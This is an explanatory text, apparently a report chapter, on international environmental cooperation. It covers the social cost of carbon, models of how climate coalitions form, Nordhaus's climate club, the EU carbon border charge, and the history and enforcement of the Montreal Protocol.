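The United States has formally used the social cost of carbon in assessing regulations since 2010. Lazarus (2024), in a discussion of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, cites a government estimate of $51 a tonne and an influential 2022 estimate of $185. With figures of this size, acting alone looks unattractive. On conventional assumptions, Bilal and Känzig estimate a social cost of $149 a tonne and a domestic cost to the United States of $22, and they put the average cost of policies that cut emissions at $80. Cutting a tonne would therefore cost the United States more than it gains but less than the world gains (*b* < *c* < *B*), as in the example of the Great Lakes.

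### The argument that large economies gain by cutting alone

Bilal and Känzig (2024) think the conventional figures are far too low. Earlier studies mostly compared each country's output in its warmer and cooler years, after removing anything that affected all countries at once. This also removed the shared effect of a warm year for the whole planet, which brings more droughts, storms and heatwaves in many places. Their paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, revised in January 2026 and since published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, measures the effect of global temperature instead.

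Bilal and Känzig separate each year's unexpected change in global temperature from the long-run trend, then track output per person over the next ten years. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise of 1°C is associated with a fall in world output per person that reaches 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. Data on 43 countries going back to 1860 give a peak fall of 18%. These temperature rises partly fade, so a permanent rise should have a larger effect. Bilal and Känzig divide the accumulated loss of output by the accumulated warming and conclude that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by more than 20%. Earlier studies of the same kind had found 1% to 3%.

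They then feed these results into a model of economic growth, together with a climate model's prediction of the warming from one extra tonne. Discounting at 2% a year, they get a social cost of $1,207 a tonne. For the 2025 paper, they repeated the calculation separately for the United States and the European Union and got domestic costs of $226 and $216 a tonne.

To convert these figures into an amount of emissions cuts, Bilal and Känzig use a cost curve published in 2021 by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. It ranks ways of cutting American emissions by cost. Some cleaner electricity and transport costs nothing extra, while removing carbon dioxide directly from the air costs more than $240 a tonne. Because the cuts would be gradual up to 2050, the domestic costs fall to $182 and $174.

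| Damages counted | Share of the US economy worth decarbonising alone | Share of the EU economy worth decarbonising alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| Conventional estimate | 30% | 32% |
| Estimate from global temperature | 86% | 84% |

The European results borrow the American cost curve, so they are less secure.

The American figure resembles the ozone result. If the United States cut its emissions steadily until they were 86% lower after 25 years, it would avoid about 53 billion tonnes of emissions and 0.024°C of warming. That temperature difference would be hardly noticeable, but in Bilal and Känzig's model, a further 2°C of warming costs the United States about half of its output by 2100, so avoiding 0.024°C is worth roughly 0.6% of American output in that year. Because the American economy is so large, even this small benefit per dollar of output can justify an expensive policy.

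This reasoning does not extend to small countries, because the domestic cost of emissions rises with the size of the economy. A country with similar vulnerability and a hundredth of America's output would lose only about $2 from each tonne it emits. Bilal and Känzig accept that smaller economies may not gain from cutting emissions alone. They also think international coordination matters, because even America's domestic cost is only about a sixth of the worldwide damage.

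### How far to trust the new estimate

The global estimate has changed with each version, from $1,056 a tonne to $1,367 and then to $1,207. The American estimate rose from $211 (Harvard Gazette, 2024) to $226. These changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the latest global estimate, whose 95% confidence interval runs from $399 to $2,015 a tonne.

In the 2025 paper, the United States bore about 17% of the world's damage. If that share still holds, the central estimate implies a domestic cost of about $200, but the bottom of the range implies only $66, which is less than the average policy cost of $80. Some cuts would still be worthwhile, since many cost less than the average. Because the cost curve is nearly a straight line, we can roughly estimate that, at the bottom of the range, the United States would gain by acting alone to decarbonise about 40% of its economy, half the headline figure.

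The confidence interval is also valid only if the method is sound, which critics dispute. Global temperature strays from its trend by only about 0.1°C from year to year. The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* objects that the first version derived its huge effect from these small movements, and only after an unusual combination of data-processing steps. Bilal and Känzig now report the same results with several other ways of removing the trend, which answers part of the objection. They acknowledge that they must still assume that what holds for small, temporary changes also holds for large, permanent ones.

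Curtin and Burgess reran the analysis in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* and make a more damaging criticism. The method works only if whatever causes a temperature surprise affects output through temperature alone. El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, raises global temperature, but it also shifts rain and storms around the world. The method would attribute all the resulting losses to temperature, and would then project the same losses from an equal amount of greenhouse warming. Curtin reports that the results from 1960 to 2019, which are used to calculate the cost of carbon, are sensitive to El Niño. Results from the longer data are more robust, but those data omit many of the countries most exposed to the climate. Bilal and Känzig say they get comparable estimates when they exclude El Niño. Until someone explains why the two teams reach different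 answers from the same data, the 86% figure is a weak basis for policy.

Another reason for caution is the size of the loss that Bilal and Känzig attribute to past warming. They calculate that world output per person would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960, and argue that nobody noticed because the loss built up slowly and was hidden by ordinary booms and recessions. That is possible, but anyone who finds so large a loss hard to believe should also lower their estimate of the domestic cost of carbon. The EDHEC Climate Institute adds that a single worldwide relationship between temperature and output hides differences between regions. The separate American and European estimates partly avoid this problem, but each relies on only sixty years of data for one economy.

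Curtin and Burgess found similar weaknesses in the studies behind the older, lower estimates, so those are not safe to rely on either. In one well-known example, dropping 6 of more than 6,000 observations shrank the estimated effect by about a quarter. Curtin says the two do not think climate change is harmless, only that the size of the damage cannot be predicted from historical data. A government that used $22 a tonne because it seemed cautious would be relying on the same kind of evidence.

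### How cheap clean technology changes the sum

When the benefit is this uncertain, the cost deserves a closer look. Garvin Jabusch, responding to Curtin and Burgess, recommends "no-regrets" choices based on observable cost curves. For example, on the 2021 curve, the United States would gain by decarbonising 23% of its economy even if warming did no damage (first row of the last table).

Cheaper technology enlarges that share. If better batteries and solar panels cut the cost of avoiding each tonne by $30, the share of the American economy worth decarbonising alone would rise from 30% to about 40%, using the conventional estimate of damages. Raising that estimate by $30 a tonne would have the same effect. A small country's decision depends almost entirely on cost, because each tonne it avoids spares it only a dollar or two of climate damage. It will cut its emissions alone if clean power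 is cheaper than coal, and probably not otherwise.

A country can also reduce other countries' emissions by developing technology. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that a rich country could decarbonise with existing equipment, but if it pays to make that equipment cheaper, poorer countries can use it too. The warming table does not include this effect. An invention that reduced the world's fossil emissions by 0.1% would avoid 38 million tonnes a year, more than New Zealand emits. Knowledge is a best-shot good, so the size of the inventing country does not limit the invention's effect. However, the country can take credit only for the difference it made. If another country would have produced the same battery three years later, that difference is having the battery three years sooner.

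The effect is already visible in the world's emissions. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about twice what the United States emits from fossil fuels. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid, according to the Global Carbon Project. In 2026, growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles is offsetting about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add.

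Technology has not yet solved the problem because of the remaining third. Fossil emissions are projected to fall by 0.4% this year, though the projection's range includes a small rise. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the expected drop largely to the Iran conflict, which closed the strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use. Forty countries have cut their fossil emissions significantly over the past decade while their economies grew, up from 22 in the decade before, but CSIRO notes that they produce only 26% of the world's total.

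CFCs followed a similar course on a smaller scale. Public concern and restrictions at home led American producers to look for substitutes. By 1986 they had made enough progress for DuPont, the largest of them, to support an international freeze. Sunstein thinks the earlier rules gave American companies a strong incentive to innovate and left them with less to lose from a treaty. The aerosol ban could not save the ozone layer on its own, but it probably made the later agreement cheaper for the United States.

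## Calculate whether a coalition is enough

When no single country can prevent a harm, a coalition may still be able to. To judge whether it can, a government needs to know how much of the harmful activity takes place in the member countries, how far they would cut it, how much their cuts would cause it to increase elsewhere, and how fast it is already growing there.

A cut leaks when it causes the activity to grow outside the coalition. A carbon price in member countries can shift orders from their steelmakers to foreign rivals. When members burn less oil, the world price falls, and outsiders buy more. Outside governments may also relax their own policies. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that if each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, cuts by some countries give the others less reason to cut.

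Suppose the world produces 100 units of a pollutant a year, 60 of them in member countries. The members halve their output, and 15% of the cut leaks:

net cut = members' output × fraction cut × (1 − leakage rate) = 60 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 25.5

World output falls from 100 units to 74.5. But if the outsiders' original 40 units grow by 3% a year, they reach 65.5 after about 17 years, and world output is back at 100. If the 4.5 units that leaked also grow at that rate, this takes about 15 years. The next table changes one figure at a time.

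| Change to the example | Net cut | Years until the world is back at 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 17 |
| Leakage is 30% | 21 | 14 |
| Members stop polluting completely | 51 | 28 |
| Members produce 80 of the 100 units | 34 | 34 |
| Outsiders grow by 1% a year | 25.5 | 50 |

Doubling the leakage rate takes away three years, while slower growth outside the coalition adds 33. New members help because they add their own cuts and their output stops growing. The 15% leakage rate is an assumption. Leakage is hard to measure because nobody can observe what outsiders would have produced if the coalition had not acted, so a government should repeat the calculation with a range of rates.

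Although world output returns to 100 units after 17 years, it would have reached 125.5 units without the coalition's cut. Over those years the members prevent about 430 units, more than four years of the world's original output. This benefit lasts if the pollutant accumulates.

Whether the coalition is enough depends on how far output has to fall. If the harm stopped once output fell by half, the members could achieve that by ending their own pollution, but growth elsewhere would push output above 50 units again within a year. Carbon dioxide emissions have to fall further, because warming continues until the world's emissions are close to zero. China and the United States together produce 45% of fossil emissions. If both halved their emissions and 15% of the cut leaked, the world's total would fall by about 19%, and growth of 1% a year elsewhere would cancel that reduction in about 30 years.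 A climate coalition can therefore slow the harm a great deal, but it cannot stop it while large emitters stay outside.

### Why members leave

These calculations take the coalition's membership as given. Because no higher authority can enforce a treaty, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to stay in and each outsider prefers to stay out. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. A simple model shows why.

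Suppose all countries are identical, and each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every country, whoever makes it. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gains. In a coalition of *k* countries, each unit is worth *k* to the members combined, so each member cuts *k* units.

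Now suppose one member leaves:

- It cuts 1 unit instead of *k*, which saves it (*k*² − 1)/2.
- Its own cuts fall by *k* − 1 units.
- The other *k* − 1 members no longer count its benefit, so each cuts one unit less, and their cuts also fall by *k* − 1 units in total.

The country that leaves therefore loses the benefit of 2(*k* − 1) units. It stays only if this loss is at least as large as the saving:

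2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2, or 4(*k* − 1) ≥ *k*² − 1

Because *k*² − 1 equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1), dividing both sides by *k* − 1 leaves 4 ≥ *k* + 1, so *k* can be at most 3.

| Members | Saving from leaving | Loss from leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stays |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leaves |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Leaves |

The saving grows roughly with the square of the membership, but the loss grows only in proportion to it. Larger benefits, cheaper cuts or more countries in the world don't change the limit, because they either multiply the saving and the loss by the same factor or affect neither.

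With ten such countries and no treaty, each cuts 1 unit and gains 9.5 after costs. If all ten cooperated, they would cut 100 units in total and gain 50 each. A coalition of three raises the total from 10 units to only 16. Its members gain 11.5 each and the outsiders 15.5, so no outsider wants to join. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus finds the same limit of two or three members and adds that the ten countries might form five separate pairs. That would raise the total to 20 units, a fifth of what full cooperation would achieve.

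### When a large coalition can hold

The limit changes if each country can only choose whether to contribute, not how much, as in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997). In the simplest version, contributing costs a country *c*, and every contribution is worth *b* to each country. A group of *k* members gains by contributing only if *kb* > *c*, so the stable size is the smallest *k* that satisfies this condition. If one member leaves a coalition of that size, the others do better to stop contributing too. Each member therefore has a strong reason to stay, because by leaving it would lose the whole benefit of the treaty.

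This number can be large. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 149, the coalition needs 150 members. In a world of 150 countries, all would join, but each would gain only 1. If *c* is 4 instead, universal cooperation would gain each country 146, but a coalition of five would be large enough to hold together. Its members would gain 1 each, the other 145 countries would gain 5 each, and the world would miss about 97% of the possible gain. Barrett concludes that agreements hold together best when there is least to gain from them.

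Barrett thinks the ozone treaty fits this pattern, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other did. That claim seems too strong, since European governments had resisted deep cuts and the United States stood to gain more from other countries' cuts than from its own.

The limit remains even when countries deal with each other repeatedly. Barrett considers countries that make the same choice every year and punish a defector by withholding their contributions until it has made amends by contributing alone. In the example with a cost of 4, each of the other 149 countries would receive 1 a year during the punishment but 146 if they forgave the defector at once, so the threat is not believable. A country that cheats while staying in the treaty can do no worse than behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter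 them from cheating.

The model with a limit of three fits carbon dioxide better, since a country can cut its emissions by any amount. But that limit depends on the model's assumptions about costs and benefits, and larger coalitions can be stable with other cost curves. In a model by Pethig where capital can move between countries, coalitions again have two or three members, but an agreement among all countries may also hold if the pollution is not too harmful.

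Real countries also differ greatly, so Nordhaus simulates 15 countries and regions that vary in size, trade and the cost of cutting emissions. Without a penalty for staying out, none of them joins a coalition. A coalition that starts with the countries that had binding Kyoto targets also collapses. The simulation assumes that governments pursue only their national economic interest, but real governments sometimes do more, as many did under Kyoto. However, a long list of members is weak evidence against the theory, because countries may sign a treaty that requires little more than they would have done anyway.

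### Minimum participation and side payments

Many treaties take effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified them. Such a clause seems to solve the problem. Suppose the ten identical countries draft a treaty that requires each to cut 10 units, but only if all ten join. A country that refuses would apparently gain 9.5 instead of 50.

But if one country did refuse, the other nine could sign a new treaty among themselves. Each would then cut 9 units and gain 41.5, far more than the 9.5 each would get with no treaty. The country that refused would gain 81.5. So the clause gives a country no reason to join if it expects the others to renegotiate.

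The clause is effective when the remaining countries would truly prefer to give up, as in the contribute-or-not model. Barrett observes that most treaties attract more members than their clauses require. He infers that the clauses mainly coordinate countries that are willing to act, but not with too few partners.

A treaty can also gain members by requiring smaller cuts from each. The coalition of three and its seven outsiders cut 16 units at a total cost of 17. If all ten countries cut 1.6 units each, they would achieve the same total at a cost of only 12.8, because no country would have to make the most expensive cuts. For this reason, Barrett's 2000 article favours broad and shallow treaties over narrow and deep ones for problems such as climate change. However, members of such a treaty still free-ride by promising too little.

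Paying reluctant countries to join can help when countries differ in what they stand to gain, but Nordhaus warns that bargaining over money can also break up a coalition. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and any two of them can change the agreement. Two could vote to take 110 each and leave the third 80. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and any new division could be overturned in the same way. Nordhaus therefore leaves side payments out of his proposal, though he would excuse the poorest countries from the obligations until their incomes rise.

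### Nordhaus's climate club

Members that punish a free-rider by polluting more also harm themselves. A penalty unrelated to climate, such as a tariff, can avoid this. A small tariff may even benefit the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost by lowering their prices. In the club that Nordhaus proposes, each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, through a tax or any other method. Members trade with one another as before but charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them.

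One of his examples shows the effect on the United States when the minimum price is $25 a tonne and all the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are yearly gains in billions of 2011 dollars.

| | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining the club raises American spending on emissions cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion, but reduces climate damage to the country by only another $3.4 billion. With a 4% tariff, the United States loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out, and gains $36.7 billion by taxing outsiders if it joins. That gain shrinks as the club grows, because there are fewer outsiders to tax. But even without that gain, the United States would lose $1.2 billion as a member and $8.6 billion as an outsider, so it would still join.

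Nordhaus ran the simulation for four carbon prices and for tariffs from zero to 10%. He counted a coalition as stable only if no group of countries could do better by joining or leaving together.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in world emissions if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | All regions join at low tariffs |
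| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% or more secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a $100 minimum, most regions prefer to pay the tariff. As they leave, the penalty weakens because fewer countries are left to impose it. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower with a $100 minimum than with a $50 one. A higher minimum widens the gap between the carbon price a country would set alone and the one the club requires, so the cost of joining rises steeply while the damage from the tariff stays the same. For example, a large country that bears a tenth of the world's damage would have to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join a $25 club, and from $10 to $100 to join a $100 club.

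This is a serious limitation, because the club works best at prices far below the $149 social cost of carbon that Bilal and Känzig estimate even on conventional assumptions. But the simulation uses data from 2011, and clean technology has become much cheaper since. Nordhaus found that the cost of cutting emissions considerably affected the results at $50 and $100, so a club might now sustain a higher price than he calculated.

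Nordhaus also assumes that non-members do not retaliate with their own tariffs. If they did, members could lose much of their gain from trade, and a trade war might cost more than the club was worth. He proposes that governments amend trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a country that wants to stay out has little reason to agree to that. The burden would also fall unevenly. Across the simulations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon, in only 45%.

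Barrett is more doubtful about trade penalties. He argued in a 2000 article that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were credible mainly because of leakage, since countries that had given up CFCs had their own reasons to keep production from moving abroad. For climate change, he thought that governments would need to charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them, and that nobody could calculate those emissions for every product. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he adds that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead.

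### The European Union's carbon border charge

The European Union is now trying the kind of charge that Barrett considered impractical. Its carbon market requires factories to hold permits for their emissions, but the EU has given many away so that companies could compete with rivals from countries with lower carbon costs. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is meant to replace the free permits by charging importers for the emissions from making their goods. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to selected goods in six sectors. *CBAM Documentation for African Exporters* (2026) lists these as cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt unless the goods are electricity or hydrogen.

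It is too early to measure how much leakage the charge prevents. Importers cannot buy certificates for this year's emissions until 1 February 2027, according to Silva's *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026). The European Commission did not issue guidance for the people who will check foreign factories' emissions until August, as The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026) reports. Companies may already be changing suppliers in anticipation, but one year of trade figures would not be enough to separate the charge's effect from other causes.

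The best available evidence comes from the projections for China in *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), published by the climate campaign group Sandbag. China exported 11.2 million tonnes of the covered goods to the EU in 2025. If these goods have the country's average emissions, the charge will reach €1,385 million a year, or about €124 a tonne of goods, when it is fully phased in by 2034. Prices in Europe should also rise as producers there lose their free permits, which would reduce the net cost to €935 million.

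Chinese companies could avoid most of this by sending Europe their cleanest products. Neder estimates that the charge would then fall to €303 million, and higher prices would leave the exporters €147 million better off. Only 0.8% of China's flat steel falls under the charge, and a single low-carbon plant that blends its output with scrap could supply almost all of that steel. If companies only redirect steel they already make cleanly, they reduce the charge without reducing China's emissions. Neder says the EU is gradually closing such loopholes, though some remain.

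These figures support Nordhaus's argument that charges on the carbon in traded goods do little to make countries join a coalition. Such a charge affects only a country's exports, while most of its emissions may come from power stations and factories that serve customers at home. His uniform tariff is cruder, but it would put far more of a country's trade at risk.

The European charge gives other governments one reason to price carbon. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, so a government that charges its own exporters keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. According to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026), the Commission set detailed rules for the deduction in November, and they explicitly include Turkey's carbon market. Neder expects the deduction to be very small for Chinese companies, because China gives its companies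 free permits too.

Barrett was partly right to worry about measurement. The EU began with a few basic materials, and importers who lack a factory's actual figures can use default values. Neder calculates that small exporters of flat steel may find the default cheaper than collecting the data. But an exporter who relies on defaults gains nothing by making its factory cleaner.

On 1 December the EU's member governments and parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 products made from the basic materials, starting in 2028. They have yet to adopt the deal, which also contains an "emergency brake" for when prices spike (Silva 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). Without the extension, a foreign manufacturer could avoid the charge by turning steel into finished parts before shipping it, so the wider scope should reduce leakage. It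 will also complicate the system by requiring emissions figures for goods with longer and more complex supply chains.

### The carbon market coalition launched at COP30

Another group of countries is trying to cooperate without penalties. At COP30, the United Nations climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, governments endorsed the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets. In a compliance market, the law requires companies to hold permits for their emissions. Souto and Otero, writing for the conference's Brazilian hosts, reported that 18 countries had endorsed the plan within about a week. The EU, China and Brazil launched the coalition in Florence on 7 May 2026, and Germany and New Zealand joined there, according to ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*. Brazil will chair it for two years.

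Its hosts spoke of a common framework for pricing carbon, but the declaration is less ambitious. The excerpts from it in the Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration* describe a forum where members share lessons about carbon pricing and accounting. Members will explore ways to make their markets work together only "in the long term". The aims include neither a minimum carbon price nor a penalty for staying out. Under the theory of self-enforcing agreements, such a coalition should attract members easily, but membership alone will give them little reason to cut emissions further.

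The coalition could still make a stronger agreement easier to reach. Membership is open to countries with nationwide compliance markets, and the EU wants the group to work on monitoring and comparable carbon accounting, according to ChemXplore's *EU, Brazil and China launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*. Customs officials need comparable figures to decide how much of a foreign carbon price to deduct, and a climate club would need them to check whether each member had met the minimum price. Because the coalition includes China, the largest emitter, a later agreement among the members on even a low minimum price would start with a much larger share of emissions than the two or three average-sized countries in the simple model.

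## Bring every producer into an agreement: the Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Several of them had spent years resisting limits like the ones it set. Every country has since ratified it, which is rare for a treaty, as WMO notes.

### From stalemate to treaty

In the early 1980s the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on most CFC spray cans. Most of them already had such a ban at home. The European Community instead proposed a cap on the capacity of CFC factories. It already had such a cap, and its factories could raise their output without reaching it. Each side proposed a measure that would cost its own companies almost nothing more. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical.

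Two months later three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in spring had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole, and nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The aircraft measurements that pointed to chlorine came only around the time of the signing. The negotiators therefore based their case on projections of gradual loss worldwide. But the hole probably made delay harder to defend, because it showed that the ozone layer could change quickly and without warning.

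DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in September 1986, partly because it had made progress on substitutes. It also had reason to fear that the US government would regulate alone again. European rivals could then have gone on selling cheap CFCs while American companies sold substitutes that cost several times as much. DuPont therefore wanted a treaty that included as many producing countries as possible, which would protect it from being undercut and create a market for the new chemicals.

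When talks on limits began in December 1986, the American negotiators wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, but the European Community wanted little more than the freeze. West Germany pressed its partners to go further, while Britain and France, which had large producers, resisted longest. The two sides agreed on terms roughly midway between their positions.

### What each provision was for

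The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level and, by the end of the 1990s, to 50% below. It also froze the use of three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. The limit applied to total use, with each gas weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A country could therefore keep using a gas it valued if it cut its use of others further, as Japan wanted to do with a solvent for cleaning electronics.

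Governments arrived at the 50% cut by bargaining, and it had little to do with what would protect the ozone layer. The most important CFCs last so long that even halved emissions would have added them to the air faster than sunlight destroyed them. Estimates at the time suggested that stopping the build-up would take a cut of about 85%. The Environmental Protection Agency's projection that the treaty would leave almost no ozone loss by 2100 was too optimistic, because models of the period lacked the chemistry that produces the ozone hole.

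The negotiators dealt with this by making the limits easy to change. Members can vote to tighten the limits on a listed chemical, and the change, called an adjustment, binds all of them without further ratification. The original rules required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' consumption. Since 1990 an adjustment has needed majorities among both rich and developing countries, though in practice members have decided by consensus. In 1990 members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

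Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person per year could wait ten years before making cuts. The delay addressed the complaint that rich countries had caused the problem, but it also allowed use to grow a lot. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people. At 0.3 kilograms each, they could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the world used in 1986. Both countries were far below that level, but refrigerators were spreading quickly in both.

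### Why the trade restrictions were credible

Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs, and later in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. These restrictions can draw countries in. Suppose, for illustration, that giving up CFCs would cost a country $60 million more than it would gain from a healthier ozone layer, and that trade in the restricted goods is worth $2 million for each member it trades with. The country then gains by joining only if the treaty has more than 30 members. With 20 members, it would lose $40 million in trade by staying out, so it stays out. With 40, it would lose $80 million, so it joins, and the next outsider then has 41 markets to lose.

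A treaty of this kind needs enough countries to join before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. It took effect in January 1989. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992.

Barrett argues that the threat to restrict trade was believable mainly because members wanted to prevent leakage. Without the restrictions, their companies would also have lost sales of substitutes to cheap CFC imports. Members gave up little by refusing foreign CFCs, because they made nearly all the world's supply themselves.

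The threat worked best for products that customs officers could identify. The treaty also required members to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but in 1993 members decided that this was impractical. So many countries joined the treaty that members rarely had to use the restrictions. As a result, nobody can directly measure how many countries joined because of them.

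### Why India and China needed payment

Trade restrictions put less pressure on India and China because both had large home markets and their own CFC factories. Both also had less skin cancer to prevent than the United States did, so cutting CFCs probably cost each of them more than it gained. The world as a whole stood to gain far more than the cuts cost, so side payments to the two countries could leave everyone better off.

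In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. These are the extra costs a factory bears because of the treaty. If a refrigerator maker has to spend $2 million on new equipment and another $600,000 on a more expensive coolant during the changeover, but the new design saves it $400,000, the incremental cost is $2.2 million. If the factory would have bought a new production line anyway, the fund shouldn't pay for it. A committee with equal numbers of donor and recipient countries decides which costs count, so neither side can set the amount alone.

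The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has approved more than $4 billion in total, so the first payments were a small part of the cost. But donors were paying to close a gap of up to 570,000 tonnes a year that would have defeated the purpose of their own cuts.

Members have used a similar mixture of help and pressure on countries that miss their targets. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members limited its CFC exports, and donors paid to shut its plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. A fine would not have closed the plants, and it would have been hard to collect from a government in economic collapse.

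### What the world paid and gained

Sunstein reports an estimate of the treaty's costs and benefits for the whole world from 1987 to 2060:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the chemicals | $235 billion |
| Damage avoided to fisheries, farming and materials | $459 billion |
| Cases of skin cancer avoided | 20.6 million |
| Deaths from skin cancer avoided | 333,500 |
| Cases of cataract avoided | 129 million |

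Even with no value placed on health, the benefits are almost twice the costs, and the net gain is $224 billion. Valuing each avoided death at $2 million raises the net gain to $891 billion. Sunstein's net figure, which also includes the value of lives saved, is slightly higher than the sum of the listed items, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

These benefits are smaller than the $3,575 billion that the Environmental Protection Agency expected for the United States alone, but the agency's projection ran to 2165, and most of the deaths it included would have come long after 2060. Subtracting one estimate from the other therefore wouldn't show what other countries gained. In both estimates, the benefits are well above the costs, which is what a government needed to know when deciding whether to join.

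### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11 production

The treaty relies on governments to report what their companies produce, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. Each year, sunlight destroys about a fiftieth of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a gas once common in insulating foam. If the air holds 5 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes should disappear in a year with no emissions. If the amount falls by only 45,000 tonnes, factories and old products must have released the other 55,000.

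In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Leaks from old refrigerators and foam could not easily explain such a sudden increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

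To find the source, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, where CFC-11 concentrations jumped when the wind blew from certain directions. They used weather models to trace the air back to its origin. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found 18 Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

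The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the increase. But the foam made with CFC-11 during the increase will keep releasing it for decades.

The episode is good evidence that violations on this scale can be found and stopped, but the first public report came more than five years after the increase began. Success also depended on stations that happened to be downwind. Rigby and colleagues could not rule out sources in parts of the world without such stations, which may account for the rest of the increase. Members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed adding stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. They also failed to agree on measures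 against illegal trade.

### The ozone layer now

The protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to its secretariat. WMO reports that levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. Because the decline is so slow, the 2022 assessment projects that the ozone layer will not recover until about 2045 over the Arctic and some twenty years later over the Antarctic. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

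The weather affects the size of the ozone hole, so a single year's hole is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reports that the ozone missing over Antarctica in 2025 peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. But the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, covering 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres) at its greatest extent, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

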